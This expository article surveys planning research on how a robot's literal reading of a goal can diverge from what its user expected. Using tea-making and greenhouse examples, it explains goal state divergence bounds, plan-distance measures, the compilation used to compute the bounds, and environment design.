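# When a robot's reading of a goal differs from what its user expected, and how to measure the difference

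## How an instruction leaves the outcome open

A person who gives a robot a goal usually names one or two things that should be true at the end but expects many more. The robot can follow the instruction exactly and still produce an outcome the person did not foresee, sometimes a dangerous one. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead to a goal, have studied this gap for some years, and since 2024 a few have tried to measure it.

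*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest leaves, which happen to be low-quality ones at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard. The user is disappointed even though the robot fully met the request, because they had hoped for good leaves but either forgot to mention them or never thought of the bad ones.

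### A kitchen with five facts

Planners describe the world with *facts*, which they call *fluents*. These are statements that are true or false at a given moment. A *state* is a complete description of one moment. It lists the facts that are true, and any fact not on the list is false. A simplified kitchen might have five facts: the cupboard is open, the tea tin is open, there is hot water in the kettle, the tea is made, and the tea comes from good leaves. Five facts allow 2^5 = 32 states. At the start, all five are false. The good leaves are in the tin, the tin is in the cupboard, and some cheap leaves lie loose beside it.

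An *action* has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The robot in this kitchen has seven actions.

| Action | Must be true beforehand | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open cupboard | nothing | cupboard open | nothing |
| Close cupboard | cupboard open | nothing | cupboard open |
| Open tin | cupboard open | tin open | nothing |
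| Close tin | cupboard open, tin open | nothing | tin open |
| Boil water | nothing | hot water | nothing |
| Brew with loose leaves | cupboard open, hot water | tea made | hot water, good leaves |
| Brew from tin | cupboard open, tin open, hot water | tea made, good leaves | hot water |

Anything an action is not listed as changing stays the same. The starting state and the table together form the *robot model*, the robot's own description of where it begins, what it can do and what results from each action.

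The *goal specification* is the set of facts the user asks the robot to make true, here the one fact that the tea is made. Any state that contains those facts counts as success. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to such a state. Each action has a cost, which Mechergui and Sreedharan set to 1, so the cost of a plan is the number of actions in it.

The shortest plan for making tea takes three actions: open the cupboard, boil the water and brew the loose leaves. Using the tea in the tin takes four. If the user also expects the tin and the cupboard to be shut afterwards, the robot needs six. If the user asks only for tea, a planner that minimises the number of actions returns the three-action plan, which makes poor tea and leaves the cupboard open.

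### Why side effects follow

If a model has *n* facts and the goal fixes *g* of them, the other *n − g* can each be true or false, so up to 2^(n−g) states satisfy the request. In the kitchen, that makes 2^4 = 16 states, and the robot can reach all of them with enough actions. In most models the number is lower, because some facts exclude each other (a cup cannot stand on the table and on the shelf at once), but it is still very large. With fifty facts and a goal that fixes three, the upper limit is 2^47, or about 141 trillion states.

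A cost-minimising planner checks only whether each end state satisfies the goal, then chooses the plan with the lowest cost. It will choose a plan whose end state is much worse for the user if that plan costs one action less. When two plans have the same cost, the choice can depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which the program examines the actions.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a *side effect* as any change a plan makes that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The open cupboard is a side effect, but the bad tea is not, because "the tea comes from good leaves" was false before the robot started and is still false when it finishes. The user is complaining about a change that did not happen, so a robot could avoid every side effect it can and still disappoint. To capture that disappointment, the outcome has to be compared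 with the *expected state*, the state the user believes the world will be in when the robot has finished.

Suppose the user expects tea made from good leaves, with everything shut afterwards. The result of the three-action plan differs from this in two facts, the quality of the leaves and the open cupboard. If the user asks for tea from good leaves, the optimal plan has four actions and leaves both the cupboard and the tin open, which is again two differences. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) calls the set of such facts the *goal state divergence*. Its size is the same in both cases, though most people would prefer the second result.

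People doing classical planning could mostly ignore this, because they wrote both the model and the goal, and put into the model only what mattered for the task. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that this changes when models are learned from data, because such a model may contain a great many facts, and the person who sets the goal may not know what they are. So *n* grows, while *g* is still limited by a person's patience. They also point out that larger models have a benefit, since a planner can avoid breaking a vase only if its model has a fact for whether the vase is broken.

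### Where false expectations come from

The arithmetic does not explain why people leave out part of what they want. In *Human-aware AI*, Sreedharan (2023) attributes the problem to differences between a person and a machine in what they know about the task, how well they reason about it, and the vocabulary they use for it. The article belongs to human-aware planning, a line of research in which the robot's software tracks what the user believes about the robot.

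A difference in knowledge means that the *user's model of the robot* (what the user believes about its starting state, its actions and their effects) differs from the robot model. In Sreedharan's version of the tea story, the good tea bags are on a shelf next to the robot and the bad ones are in another room. The user sees no need to say which bags to use. That would be right if the robot could reach the shelf, but it cannot.

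Asking people to be more thorough has limited value because, as Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, people leave out what they take to be obvious or unavoidable. In their example, a tourist asks for a way to the art museum and wants to see the city centre on the way. The tourist does not mention this, believing that every route crosses the river and passes through the centre. But the tourist does not know about the city's metro, and the metro route skips both.

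A user who has all the facts right can still expect the wrong plan from a robot, because the two may reason differently. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) notes that a person and an AI system with identical information may arrive at different decisions. People have limited time and attention, so a user might know about the loose leaves, the tin and the cost of every action, yet never work out that the loose leaves save a step. The robot can also miss the better plan, since some planners settle for plans far from the best.

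The user may be unable to express a wish at all if the robot's vocabulary has no fact for it. Without the fact "the tea comes from good leaves", the robot in the kitchen example has four facts left, and good tea and bad tea become the same state. No goal specification can then distinguish them, however often the user says "good leaves". Sometimes the user and the robot share a word but apply it differently. Klassen and colleagues mention a learned fact called *small*, where the user cannot tell how small an object has to be. Missing facts also make measurement harder, because a count of differing facts leaves out any difference the model has no fact for. Sikes and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the user and robot share the same facts.

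Research has covered the three differences unevenly. Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024), in *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, reviewed 46 papers from four AI conferences between 2020 and 2023. The great majority modelled what people know, a few modelled how people reason, and only a couple dealt with vocabulary. They found the papers by keyword search, so the count covers only part of the field, but Sreedharan's article likewise reports a lack of alignment methods for differences in reasoning and vocabulary.

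Klassen and colleagues point out that untrained users may expect a machine to fill in an incomplete request as another person would, following social norms such as not injuring anyone. This common expectation doesn't fit neatly into the scheme because it is a belief about how the robot reads goals, and a user can hold it even if everything they believe about the kitchen is correct.

### What a robot's body leads people to expect

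Users build their model of a robot from sources such as experience with an earlier machine and the robot's appearance. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) examines appearance as a source of harm. It separates a robot's *medium*, the equipment through which it acts on the world (wheels, a gripper, a voice), from its *form*, the signal that this equipment sends about what the robot can do and how. For example, people expect a humanoid robot to be able to pick up a box, and to pick it up roughly as they would.

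Their example is Atlas, the humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. Atlas has a human shape but more degrees of freedom than a human body, and it can stand up in ways no person could. Someone nearby who judges by its shape will misjudge what it may do next. To prevent such mistakes, designers can remove misleading features, such as eyes that cannot see or a label like "friend", and restrict or extend the robot's movements to suit its shape. Where a mismatch remains, they can show people demonstrations and describe the mismatch openly. The argument rests on examples, with no test of what people expect when they see Atlas. It is still a plausible account of where false knowledge comes from, which the planning papers lack because they mostly take the user's beliefs as given.

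Van Lier and colleagues' larger claim is that autonomous robots cannot be fully aligned with human values. They ask who has the authority to choose the values, which values to include, what happens when values change, and whether anyone can encode them with all their exceptions. They conclude that designers should ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable. Their answer is that the remaining risk must have credible limits, the decision to tolerate it must be publicly defensible, and the assessment must stay open to revision.

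The impossibility claim matters little for a kitchen with five facts, because a patient user could specify all of them. It matters for the robots the paper is about, which keep learning after they leave the factory, so nobody can list every fact in advance. An open tin and a burnt-out kitchen would each add one to a count of facts, but the conditions for acceptable risk also include how severe a harm is and whether anyone can undo it.

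### What the robot does not know about the user

The robot may not have access to the user's model of it, the plan the user has in mind, or the *true goal*, which is everything the user needs to be true at the end, stated or not.

To compute the expected state, the robot's software starts from the situation as the user believes it to be and applies each action in the user's plan with the effects the user believes it has. This calculation does not use the true goal.

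Knowing the user's model is not enough to determine which outcome the user expects. Even if the user's beliefs about the kitchen match the robot model in every entry, the user might picture tea from the tin or from the loose leaves, with the cupboard open or shut, and all sixteen end states remain possible. Sikes and colleagues acknowledge this about their own measure. Even with a known model, several plans may reach the goal, and the user could be thinking of any of them, so they work with the largest and smallest divergence that the two models allow. Knowing the expected plan without the model is not enough either. If the user imagines the robot brewing from the tin and also believes that it always shuts things behind it, the plan does not include the second belief. Software could derive the plan from the model by assuming that people expect an optimal plan in their own model, but this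 works only where all the optimal plans end in the same state, and only for users who reason well enough to find one.

The true goal usually specifies fewer facts than the expected state. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the user's plan, as the user understands it, would achieve the true goal, so the true goal includes everything in the goal specification and nothing beyond the facts that are true in the expected state. If *k* facts are true there and the user stated *g* of them, 2^(k−g) candidates remain. In the kitchen *k* is 2 and *g* is 1, which leaves "tea" and "tea from good leaves". (A goal in this notation lists only what should be true, so a user who insists on a shut cupboard needs a separate fact, "the cupboard is shut".) Even if a robot knew the expected state, it would still have to find out which parts of it matter. A robot that knew the true goal could plan for it directly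 and satisfy the user, but it could not calculate the divergence, because a true goal also leaves facts open.

### Scores in place of goals

Much work on misdirected robots replaces the goal with a *reward function*, a rule that gives numerical scores to states or actions. The robot tries to maximise its total score. The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, a starting state, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces rewards more the later they arrive. A solution is a *policy*, a rule that names an action for every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. A goal can be written as a special case of a reward function, as Tulli and colleagues do by giving a small positive reward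 for reaching a goal state and zero for everything else.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) treats a reward function as another way for a user to specify a task, and it leaves the outcome open in much the same way. If the kitchen robot earns 10 points once, when the tea is made, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, then tea from the loose leaves, made on the third action, is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. Tea from the tin takes one more action and is worth 7.29. Closing the cupboard earns nothing. To get the good tea from the tin, the user would have to set its reward above 11.1 points, and working out that figure requires knowing that the tin takes the robot one extra step.

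## A greenhouse robot: counting the facts that differ

Sikes and colleagues introduce goal state divergence with the example of a greenhouse robot. A user asks it to water some plants under a row of heat lamps, expecting it to carry the water in a pail. But the optimal plan in the robot model uses a nearby hose. The robot sprays the plants and everything around them. The water shatters the hot lamps, sparks fall on the plants, and the greenhouse burns. The user didn't know the robot could use a hose, so they didn't think to forbid it.

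Sikes (2025) later developed the measure in more detail in the master's thesis *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2026) presented a revised version at the AAAI conference in a paper with the same title.

### The same greenhouse in two models

Seven facts are enough to replay the accident. *Watered* is the goal. *Pail moved* is true when the pail is out of its usual place, and *hose moved* is true when the hose is. The others are *lamps broken*, *fire*, *hose present* and *lamps covered*. At the start, only *hose present* is true.

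| Action | Must hold beforehand | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch pail | pail not moved | pail moved | nothing |
| Water from pail | pail moved | watered | nothing |
| Put pail back | pail moved | nothing | pail moved |
| Spray under bare lamps | hose present, lamps not covered | watered, hose moved, lamps broken, fire | nothing |
| Spray under covered lamps | hose present, lamps covered | watered, hose moved | nothing |

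Every action costs 1. The robot can put the pail back where it found it, but it has no such action for the hose.

The user's model of the robot contains the three pail actions but neither of the spraying actions, and otherwise matches the robot model. The user can see the hose but doesn't think of it as something the robot uses. The shortest way to water the plants therefore takes two actions in the user's model and one in the robot model.

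### What goes into the count

The *state divergence* of two states s₁ and s₂ is their symmetric difference s₁ Δ s₂, meaning the facts that are true in one of the states and false in the other. Goal state divergence applies this to the ends of two plans. Let π_H be the plan the user expects and s_H the state it leads to according to the user's model, M_H. Let π_R be the plan the robot carries out and s_R the state it leads to according to the robot model, M_R. Then

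GSD(π_H, M_H, π_R, M_R) = s_H Δ s_R

and the size of the divergence is the number of facts in that set.

Suppose the user expects the robot to fetch the pail, water the plants and leave the pail standing there, and the robot sprays.

- Expected state: *hose present, watered, pail moved*
- Robot's final state: *hose present, watered, hose moved, lamps broken, fire*

*Hose present* and *watered* appear in both, so they are not counted. That leaves *pail moved*, *hose moved*, *lamps broken* and *fire*, so the size is 4. The goal never adds to the count, because both plans achieve it.

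### Bounds for an expectation nobody stated

The calculation assumed that this user pictured the pail left out among the plants. As with the tea, another user with the same beliefs might picture a different outcome, such as the pail back on its hook. Even if the robot knows the user's plan, it may be unable to carry it out. It then has to find another way to the goal and may end up in a state the user didn't expect.

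Sikes and colleagues therefore bracket the unknown number. They take every plan that is valid in the user's model, pair it with every plan that is valid in the robot model, and record the largest and smallest divergence among the pairs:

GD↑(M_H, M_R) = max |GSD(π_H, M_H, π_R, M_R)|

GD↓(M_H, M_R) = min |GSD(π_H, M_H, π_R, M_R)|

These are bounds because the plan the user has in mind and the plan the robot carries out form one of the pairs, so their divergence cannot exceed the maximum or fall below the minimum. This holds only if the real pair is on the list. If the user imagines a plan that would fail according to their own beliefs, or if the hose bursts in a way the robot model leaves out, the real divergence may fall outside the bounds.

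The robot can fetch the pail and put it back any number of times, so there are infinitely many plans. But these plans end in only four different states in the robot model and two in the user's, which gives eight cases.

| Robot's final state | User expects pail put back | User expects pail left out |
|---|---|---|
| Pail used and put back | 0 | 1 |
| Pail used and left out | 1 | 0 |
| Hose used, pail in its place | 3 | 4 |
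| Hose used, pail left out as well | 4 | 3 |

The bounds are 0 and 4, so the outcome could match what the user expects exactly, but it could also include a fire. An upper bound of 0 would have guaranteed an exact match, and a lower bound above 0 would have made some surprise certain.

### Covering the lamps, removing the hose, moving it

Sikes and colleagues want to use the bounds mainly to guide *environment design*, which means changing the robot's surroundings in advance so that it behaves as wanted. There are three obvious changes to make in the greenhouse.

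With covers over the lamps, spraying no longer breaks anything. The worst case is now a hose out of place and a pail that is not where the user expected it, so the upper bound falls to 2. If the user doesn't know about the covers, *lamps covered* is also a difference in every pair, so the lower bound becomes 1 and the upper bound 3.

If someone takes the hose away and the user knows it is gone, only the pail can differ, so the upper bound falls to 1. It doesn't fall to 0 because the request still doesn't specify whether the pail goes back.

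Moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse seems the least troublesome option. If the longer walk raises the cost of spraying from 1 to 4, the robot's lowest-cost plan is to fetch the pail and water the plants, at a cost of 2, and it leaves the pail out as the user expected. The divergence drops from 4 to 0. The bounds stay at 0 and 4, however, because fetching the distant hose is still a valid plan and the definitions include all valid plans, however wasteful. They even include Sikes's example of a robot that turns ten full circles before it waters the flowers.

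Both the 2024 paper and the thesis acknowledge this. A designer who relies only on these bounds has to remove the hose or put it completely out of reach, and may generally make bigger changes than necessary.

### Leaving out the unlikely plans

An appendix to Sikes's thesis proposes a repair, which is to compute the bounds over likely plans only. For the robot this means its optimal plans. For the user, Sikes borrows a standard assumption from research on human-AI interaction, the *noisily rational* person, for whom a plan is more probable the less it costs:

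P(π) ∝ e^(−β · c(π))

Here c(π) is the cost of the plan and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 all plans are equally probable, and as β grows, nearly all the probability goes to the lowest-cost plans. The designer picks a probability threshold and ignores every plan below it. Since probability falls as cost rises, this is the same as ignoring the user's plans above a certain cost. (The thesis uses the same symbol for this threshold and for the base of the power; the usual base is e.)

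In the greenhouse, the user's two sensible plans are to leave the pail out, which has a cost of 2, and to put it back, which has a cost of 3. If those were the only two plans, their probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27 at β = 1, and 0.95 and 0.05 at β = 3. A threshold of 0.1 would then keep both plans at β = 1 but only the plan to leave the pail out at β = 3.

With both plans kept, the bounds are 3 and 4 before anyone moves the hose and 0 and 1 afterwards. With only the cheapest plan on each side, upper and lower bound coincide:

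| Change to the greenhouse | Robot's cheapest plan | Bounds over all plans | Divergence between cheapest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Spray | 0 and 4 | 4 |
| Cover the lamps | Spray | 0 and 2 | 2 |
| Remove the hose | Pail, left out | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Move the hose farther away | Pail, left out | 0 and 4 | 0 |

Moving the hose now counts for as much as removing it. But this measure depends on assumptions about both the user and the robot. The formula makes a user less likely to expect the pail back on its hook simply because returning it takes an extra action, although plenty of people would expect it out of habit. The user must also have some idea of the action costs, and someone has to supply β. The robot must find and follow an optimal plan, which not every planner does.

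The narrower bounds also lose the guarantee, because they hold only if the user's expected plan is above the threshold and the robot's plan is optimal. The robot plans they discard here are the ones that end in a fire. If someone borrows the pail one afternoon, the robot's optimal plan is again to use the distant hose. A greenhouse without a hose does not have this problem. I would use the narrower bounds to predict an ordinary day and the wider ones for outcomes that must never happen.

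### The gap between the bounds

After defining the two bounds, Sikes writes that the divergence is approximately the upper bound minus the lower bound. But that difference is the width of the interval, so it measures how uncertain the divergence is, not how large it is.

In another greenhouse, the robot's gripper cannot hold the pail, but the user believes that the robot waters plants in a single action that ends with the pail back on its hook. Every plan in the user's model ends with watered plants and everything in place, while every plan in the robot's model ends in a fire. The divergence is exactly 3, and so are both bounds, but subtracting one bound from the other gives 0, the value for a perfect match. In the original greenhouse, the subtraction gives 4, which is the right answer for the user who expects the pail to be left out, but only because the lower bound is 0.

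Sikes then calls the gap between the upper and lower bounds a kind of confidence interval, with a smaller gap meaning a more confident estimate. This is more accurate, although no probability is involved. The 2024 paper more cautiously describes the unknown divergence by the two bounds and the gap together.

### A misplaced pail counts as much as a fire

A misplaced pail and a fire each add 1 to the count, as the open tin and the burnt-out kitchen did. In the table of eight cases, if the user expects the pail to be left out, a robot that sprays scores 4, but a robot that first fetches the pail, leaves it on the floor and then sprays scores 3. Even more oddly, fetching the pail improves the score although it serves no purpose and the greenhouse burns either way.

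The number also depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into facts. If the model has a separate fact for each of ten lamps, the same accident scores 13 instead of 4. So it can make sense to compare the divergence of two plans within one model, but not to compare a greenhouse's divergence with a warehouse's.

Sikes lists treating all facts equally as a limitation and leaves separating harmless differences from hazardous ones to future work. One simple way would be to give each fact a weight and add up the weights of the facts that differ. The argument for the bounds would still work, since a maximum over all pairs is at least as large as the value for any one pair, whatever the value measures. If *fire* weighs 100 and everything else 1, the accident scores 103 and the misplaced pail still scores 1. But somebody has to choose the weights, and a user who left most of their wishes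 out of the request will probably leave some out of the weights too.

Adding weights would not show whether the user *wants* what they expect. Sikes assumes that a robot that reaches the expected state will avoid unwanted side effects, but if a user expects a clumsy robot to trample the seedlings, the divergence is 0 when it does. *Explicability?* (2018), a survey of research on robots whose behaviour people can interpret, discusses how hard it is to distinguish what people want from what they expect. Its example is a robot that does not vacuum while elderly residents are asleep. The residents may not want vacuuming then, or they may not expect anyone to have designed a robot that does it. The distinction is even harder to make in experiments that ask people to label behaviour as expected, because they may be reporting what they would like.

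### What happens on the way

The measure compares only the final states, so if the robot soaks the lamps and by luck they survive, none of the seven facts shows that they got wet. Sikes and colleagues raise this problem and grant that for many safety applications the states in between may matter as much as the last one. They reply that a modeller can add facts that record what happened. A fact *lamps got wet*, which spraying makes true and no action makes false, would still be true in the final state.

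*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) uses the same technique. It adds a number to the planning model that rises whenever the robot triggers a danger. A plan is safe if the robot can carry it out and the final number does not exceed a limit. The paper sets that limit at 0, so a single danger at any step makes the plan unsafe.

The reply works only if someone thinks of the event beforehand. It also makes the count less even, because an event that leaves both damage and a record counts twice. The accident scores 5 when the model includes *lamps got wet*.

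### Comparing whole plans

An older line of work, *explicable planning*, compares what the robot does at every step with what the user expects it to do. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, look for the plan that minimises

cost(π_R) + α · dist(π_R, π_H)

where dist is some measure of how far the robot's plan is from the expected one, and α sets how much extra cost the robot should accept to come closer. Their example is a robot that has to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and if it cannot move around easily, breaking the bulbs may be cheapest.

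Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, define the distance using three measures from earlier planning research, each ranging from 0 to 1.

- The *action distance* is 1 minus the share of actions that the plans have in common, out of all the different actions in either. It ignores their order.
- The *causal link distance* does the same for links, where a link consists of an action, a fact it makes true and the next action, which needs that fact.
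- The *state sequence distance* compares the two states after each step, again by the share of facts they have in common, and averages the results. Each step that only the longer plan has counts as 1.

One of their cases shows that comparing final states can miss a difference in the order of actions. A self-driving car changes lanes in three sideways moves. In one plan it switches on its indicator before moving over, and in the other it does so afterwards. The driver behind gets advance warning only in the first plan. Both plans leave the car in the left lane with the indicator on, so the goal state divergence is 0. The action distance is also 0, because both plans use the same actions. But if each state consists of two facts, the car's position and whether the indicator is on, the states differ completely after each of the first three steps and agree after the fourth, which gives a state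 sequence distance of 0.75.

The same formulas applied to the greenhouse, for a user who expects the pail left out, give these values:

| What the robot does | Facts that differ at the end | Action distance | State sequence distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waters from the pail and puts it back | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Sprays under covered lamps | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Sprays under bare lamps | 4 | 1 | 0.92 |

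The plan distances are nearly the same for a harmless use of the hose and one that burns down the greenhouse, because they measure how unexpected the robot's actions are, and both uses are about equally unexpected. So comparing plans does not account for severity either.

Kulkarni and colleagues showed people plans, asked them to mark each action as explicable or not, and trained a statistical model to predict the share of explicable actions from the three distances. The model lets the distances carry different weights. A planner then used its predictions to search for more explicable plans. On each of 13 new driving problems, ten people rated the planner's plans above the most efficient ones. In seven of the 13, the more explicable plan was less efficient.

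They also tested a physical delivery robot. Its optimal plans put drinks and electronic devices on the same tray, while its explicable plans used separate trips. Nine people preferred the separate trips. If nothing spills, both kinds of plan end in the same state, so a modeller who compares only final states would have to add a fact such as *a drink travelled next to a device* to detect a difference.

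Kulkarni and colleagues treat all the optimal plans in the user's model as expected, and measure the distance to the nearest one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) similarly counts a robot's behaviour as explicable if it conforms to any one of the plans the user expects. This is lenient, because the user may have had another of those plans in mind, a possibility that the upper bound of Sikes and colleagues covers. The book also defines *predictability*, which is higher the fewer ways the user can imagine the robot finishing what it has begun. For example, an onlooker who sees the robot pick up the pail first can already guess much of what it will do next. Goal state divergence has no counterpart to predictability, because it fixes the expectation before the robot moves.

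### When the expected plan is the dangerous one

A user's mistake can also make the plan they expect unsafe. Suppose the user knows about the hose, believes that the lamps can stand water, and expects the robot to spray. Spraying matches that expectation best, with an action distance of 0, but it starts the fire. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang) addresses this problem with a safety limit, set by the designer, that the robot must respect however well a plan fits the user's expectations. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Zhang and Montaño, 2025) extends the idea to robots that learn their behaviour.

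Comparing final states does better in this example. The user expects watered plants and a hose out of place. Spraying adds *lamps broken* and *fire*, a divergence of 2. Using the pail and putting it back differs only in *hose moved*, a divergence of 1. A robot that minimised the divergence would not use the hose. The margin is only one fact, though. If the modeller had left out *lamps broken*, both plans would have a divergence of 1.

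### Where the user's model comes from

All these numbers depend on the user's model of the robot, which Sikes and colleagues assume is available. They argue that software can learn such models and reuse them for other tasks and for other people with the same beliefs, and that in structured settings the designer may already know the model. For example, someone who worked with an earlier version of the greenhouse robot will expect the new one to have much the same abilities. If the old robot had no use for a hose, the designer can guess that the user believes the same of the new one. They also say that planning models resemble the way people ordinarily explain actions, which makes them a reasonable format for the user's beliefs.

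Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues were much less optimistic in 2015. They called the user's model "inherently hidden", hard to convey and possibly quite unlike the robot's own, and they designed a method that doesn't need it. People watched a robot's plan and labelled each action with the task it seemed to serve, or left it blank if it made no sense to them. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label. A program learned from these examples to predict the labels for new plans.

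One test of this used a robot that built towers from light and heavy blocks. The blocks looked identical to people, but the heavy ones took more effort to lift, so the robot sometimes made extra moves to avoid them. Thirteen people judged recordings of eight tasks. They could make sense of 77.8% of the actions in the plans that took the least effort and 97.3% in the plans chosen for explicability, and gave the plans average scores of 6.92 and 9.65 out of 10, respectively. The labels show which actions puzzle people but not what final state they expected, so they cannot replace the user's model in a calculation of goal state divergence.

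Kulkarni and colleagues did build a user's model for their car, using a questionnaire whose answers give some idea of how far people share the same model. Twenty licensed drivers answered eight questions about how a self-driving car should behave. All of them agreed that it should signal before changing lanes. On two other questions they split so evenly that the researchers left those points out of the model, and the researchers used the majority answer for the rest. Agreement may well be lower for greenhouse robots, because they have no rulebook or test, whereas everyone in the study had passed a test on the rules of driving.

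An error in the designer's model of the user can change the bounds over optimal plans without changing the bounds over all plans. Take again the user who knows about the hose and trusts the lamps, and suppose the designer wrongly assumes that they have never thought of the hose. The bounds over all plans are 0 and 4 under either model, but the divergence between the optimal plans is 2 under the correct model and 4 under the designer's. The narrower bounds are more informative, but they require a more accurate model of the user.

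That picture also goes out of date. *Explicability?* suggests that people may have less need for explicable behaviour as they get used to a machine's quirks. The greenhouse user will have revised their model of the robot by the time the fire is out, and a designer who still relies on lessons from the previous robot will calculate the divergence using beliefs the user no longer holds.

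## Computing the bounds and changing the greenhouse

The greenhouse has eight cases, few enough to list by hand. A model with eighty facts may have more pairs of end states than any program could check one by one. Sikes and colleagues avoid checking every pair by turning the search for each bound into a planning problem, which an ordinary planner can solve. Planning researchers call this translation a *compilation*.

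### Two plans in one problem

The combined problem contains every fact twice, so the greenhouse's seven facts become fourteen. One copy follows events in the user's model of the robot, and the other follows events in the robot model. Each model's actions change only that model's copy.

The planner first builds a plan from the user's actions. Once the plants are watered in the user's copy, a switch turns those actions off and the robot's actions on. When the plants are watered in the robot's copy too, a second switch turns the robot's actions off, so neither end state can change. The planner then has to compare the two copies of each fact. Every fact has four comparison actions, one for each combination of true and false, and the planner can use only the one that matches the values in the two copies.

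The costs of the comparisons determine which bound comes out. For the upper bound, each match is very expensive and each mismatch is free, so the cheapest solution is the pair of plans whose end states have the least in common. With a charge of 16,385 per match, the planner chooses a user who expects the pail left out and a robot that sprays:

| Fact | User's copy | Robot's copy | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
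| Watered | true | true | 16,385 |
| Hose present | true | true | 16,385 |
| Lamps covered | false | false | 16,385 |
| Pail moved | true | false | 0 |
| Hose moved | false | true | 0 |
| Lamps broken | false | true | 0 |
| Fire | false | true | 0 |

The matches add 49,155 and the three actions (fetch the pail, water, spray) add 1 each, for a total of 49,158. If the user expected the pail back in its place, there would be a fourth match and the total would be 65,544. The upper bound is four, the number of free comparisons.

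For the lower bound, mismatches have a high cost and matches have zero cost. The planner then has both sides water from the pail and leave the pail out. All seven facts match, the total cost is 4, and the lower bound is 0.

This rule is worth remembering in words because the preprint and Sikes's thesis both use their symbols inconsistently. Each text defines one symbol as the cost of agreement and another as the cost of disagreement, and uses them that way in its propositions, but swaps them in its list of actions. A programmer who copied both the propositions and the list literally would get the lower bound when trying to compute the upper one.

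### How large the penalty must be

The penalty must be large enough that the planner never chooses a worse set of comparisons to save actions. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, because removing the loop would give a shorter plan with the same result. Seven facts allow 128 states, so neither plan needs more than 127 actions, and the two together need at most 254. Sikes and colleagues require a penalty above 2 to the power of the number of facts across both copies, here 2^14 = 16,384, which is far more than the greenhouse needs.

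The formula becomes impractical in larger models. The Logistics problems in the experiments have 62 facts, which would put the penalty above 2^124, a number with 38 digits. Programs usually store whole numbers in 64 bits, which is enough for about 19 digits. A penalty just above the combined length of the two longest plans would also work, if someone could find a good upper limit on that length.

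The thesis adapts the method to the narrower bounds that count only optimal plans. It makes a robot action cost more than any possible saving on comparisons, and a user action cost more than any possible saving on comparisons and robot actions together. In the greenhouse, a match could cost 1, a robot action 8 and a user action 1,025. The planner then has to choose the user's two-action pail plan and the robot's one-action spraying plan, and it correctly finds four mismatches.

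For the lower version of these bounds, Sikes sets the penalty for a mismatch above 2^7, which breaks the layers. The robot would switch to the pail to avoid four large penalties, and the result would be 0, even though its optimal plan is still to spray. A penalty of 1 per mismatch gives the correct result, 4.

### Environment design before the greenhouse

Sikes traces environment design to 2008 work by Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes, who used limited incentives to steer an agent's decisions. Planning researchers have mostly used it instead to make an agent's goal easier to recognise. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) builds on a formulation by Keren and colleagues, who measure how hard a goal is to recognise by *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of decisions an agent can make without revealing its goal. They reduce this number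 by removing some of the agent's options.

Suppose the greenhouse robot first fetches the same pail whether its goal is to water the plants or to wash the floor. Its first action doesn't reveal the goal, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 1. If the robot may wash the floor only with a mop and bucket, its first action reveals the goal and the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) describes a related task, *plan recognition design*, where the observer wants to know which plan the agent is following.

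Sarah Keren, who worked on goal recognition design from 2014, also co-wrote the papers on goal state divergence. The method carries over well from the first problem to the second, because in both the designer starts from a worst case and looks for changes that make it less bad. But someone who recognises at once that the robot means to water the plants may still not know what the greenhouse will look like afterwards.

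### Searching for the smallest change

The *design problem* of Sikes and colleagues consists of the two models, a list of permitted changes with a cost for each, and a rule for how each change alters a model. A solution is the lowest-cost set of changes that brings both bounds down to chosen limits. The changes can affect almost any part of a model, including the effects and costs of actions.

The algorithm in the preprint covers a simpler case. The lower bound must be 0, every change adds or removes one fact in the starting state, and every change costs 1. It has two loops:

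- The outer loop sets a budget, starting at one change and rising by one whenever the inner loop runs out of options.
- The inner loop has the planner choose that number of changes and then find a user plan and a robot plan with identical end states. If it succeeds, the lower bound is 0. The program then computes the upper bound for the same changes. If that is within the limit, the search is over. Otherwise the program forbids this set of changes and the planner looks for another.

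Suppose the permitted changes in the greenhouse are covering the lamps and removing the hose, and the upper limit is 1. The budget starts at one change. Suppose the planner first tries covering the lamps. This gives bounds of 0 and 2, so the program rejects the change. The planner then tries removing the hose, which gives bounds of 0 and 1, and the program returns this change.

With an upper limit of 2, the covers would have passed, and the program would have stopped without checking whether removing the hose was better. It minimises the number of changes and does not otherwise compare designs that meet the limits. With a limit of 0, even both changes together would fail, because the pail's position can still differ.

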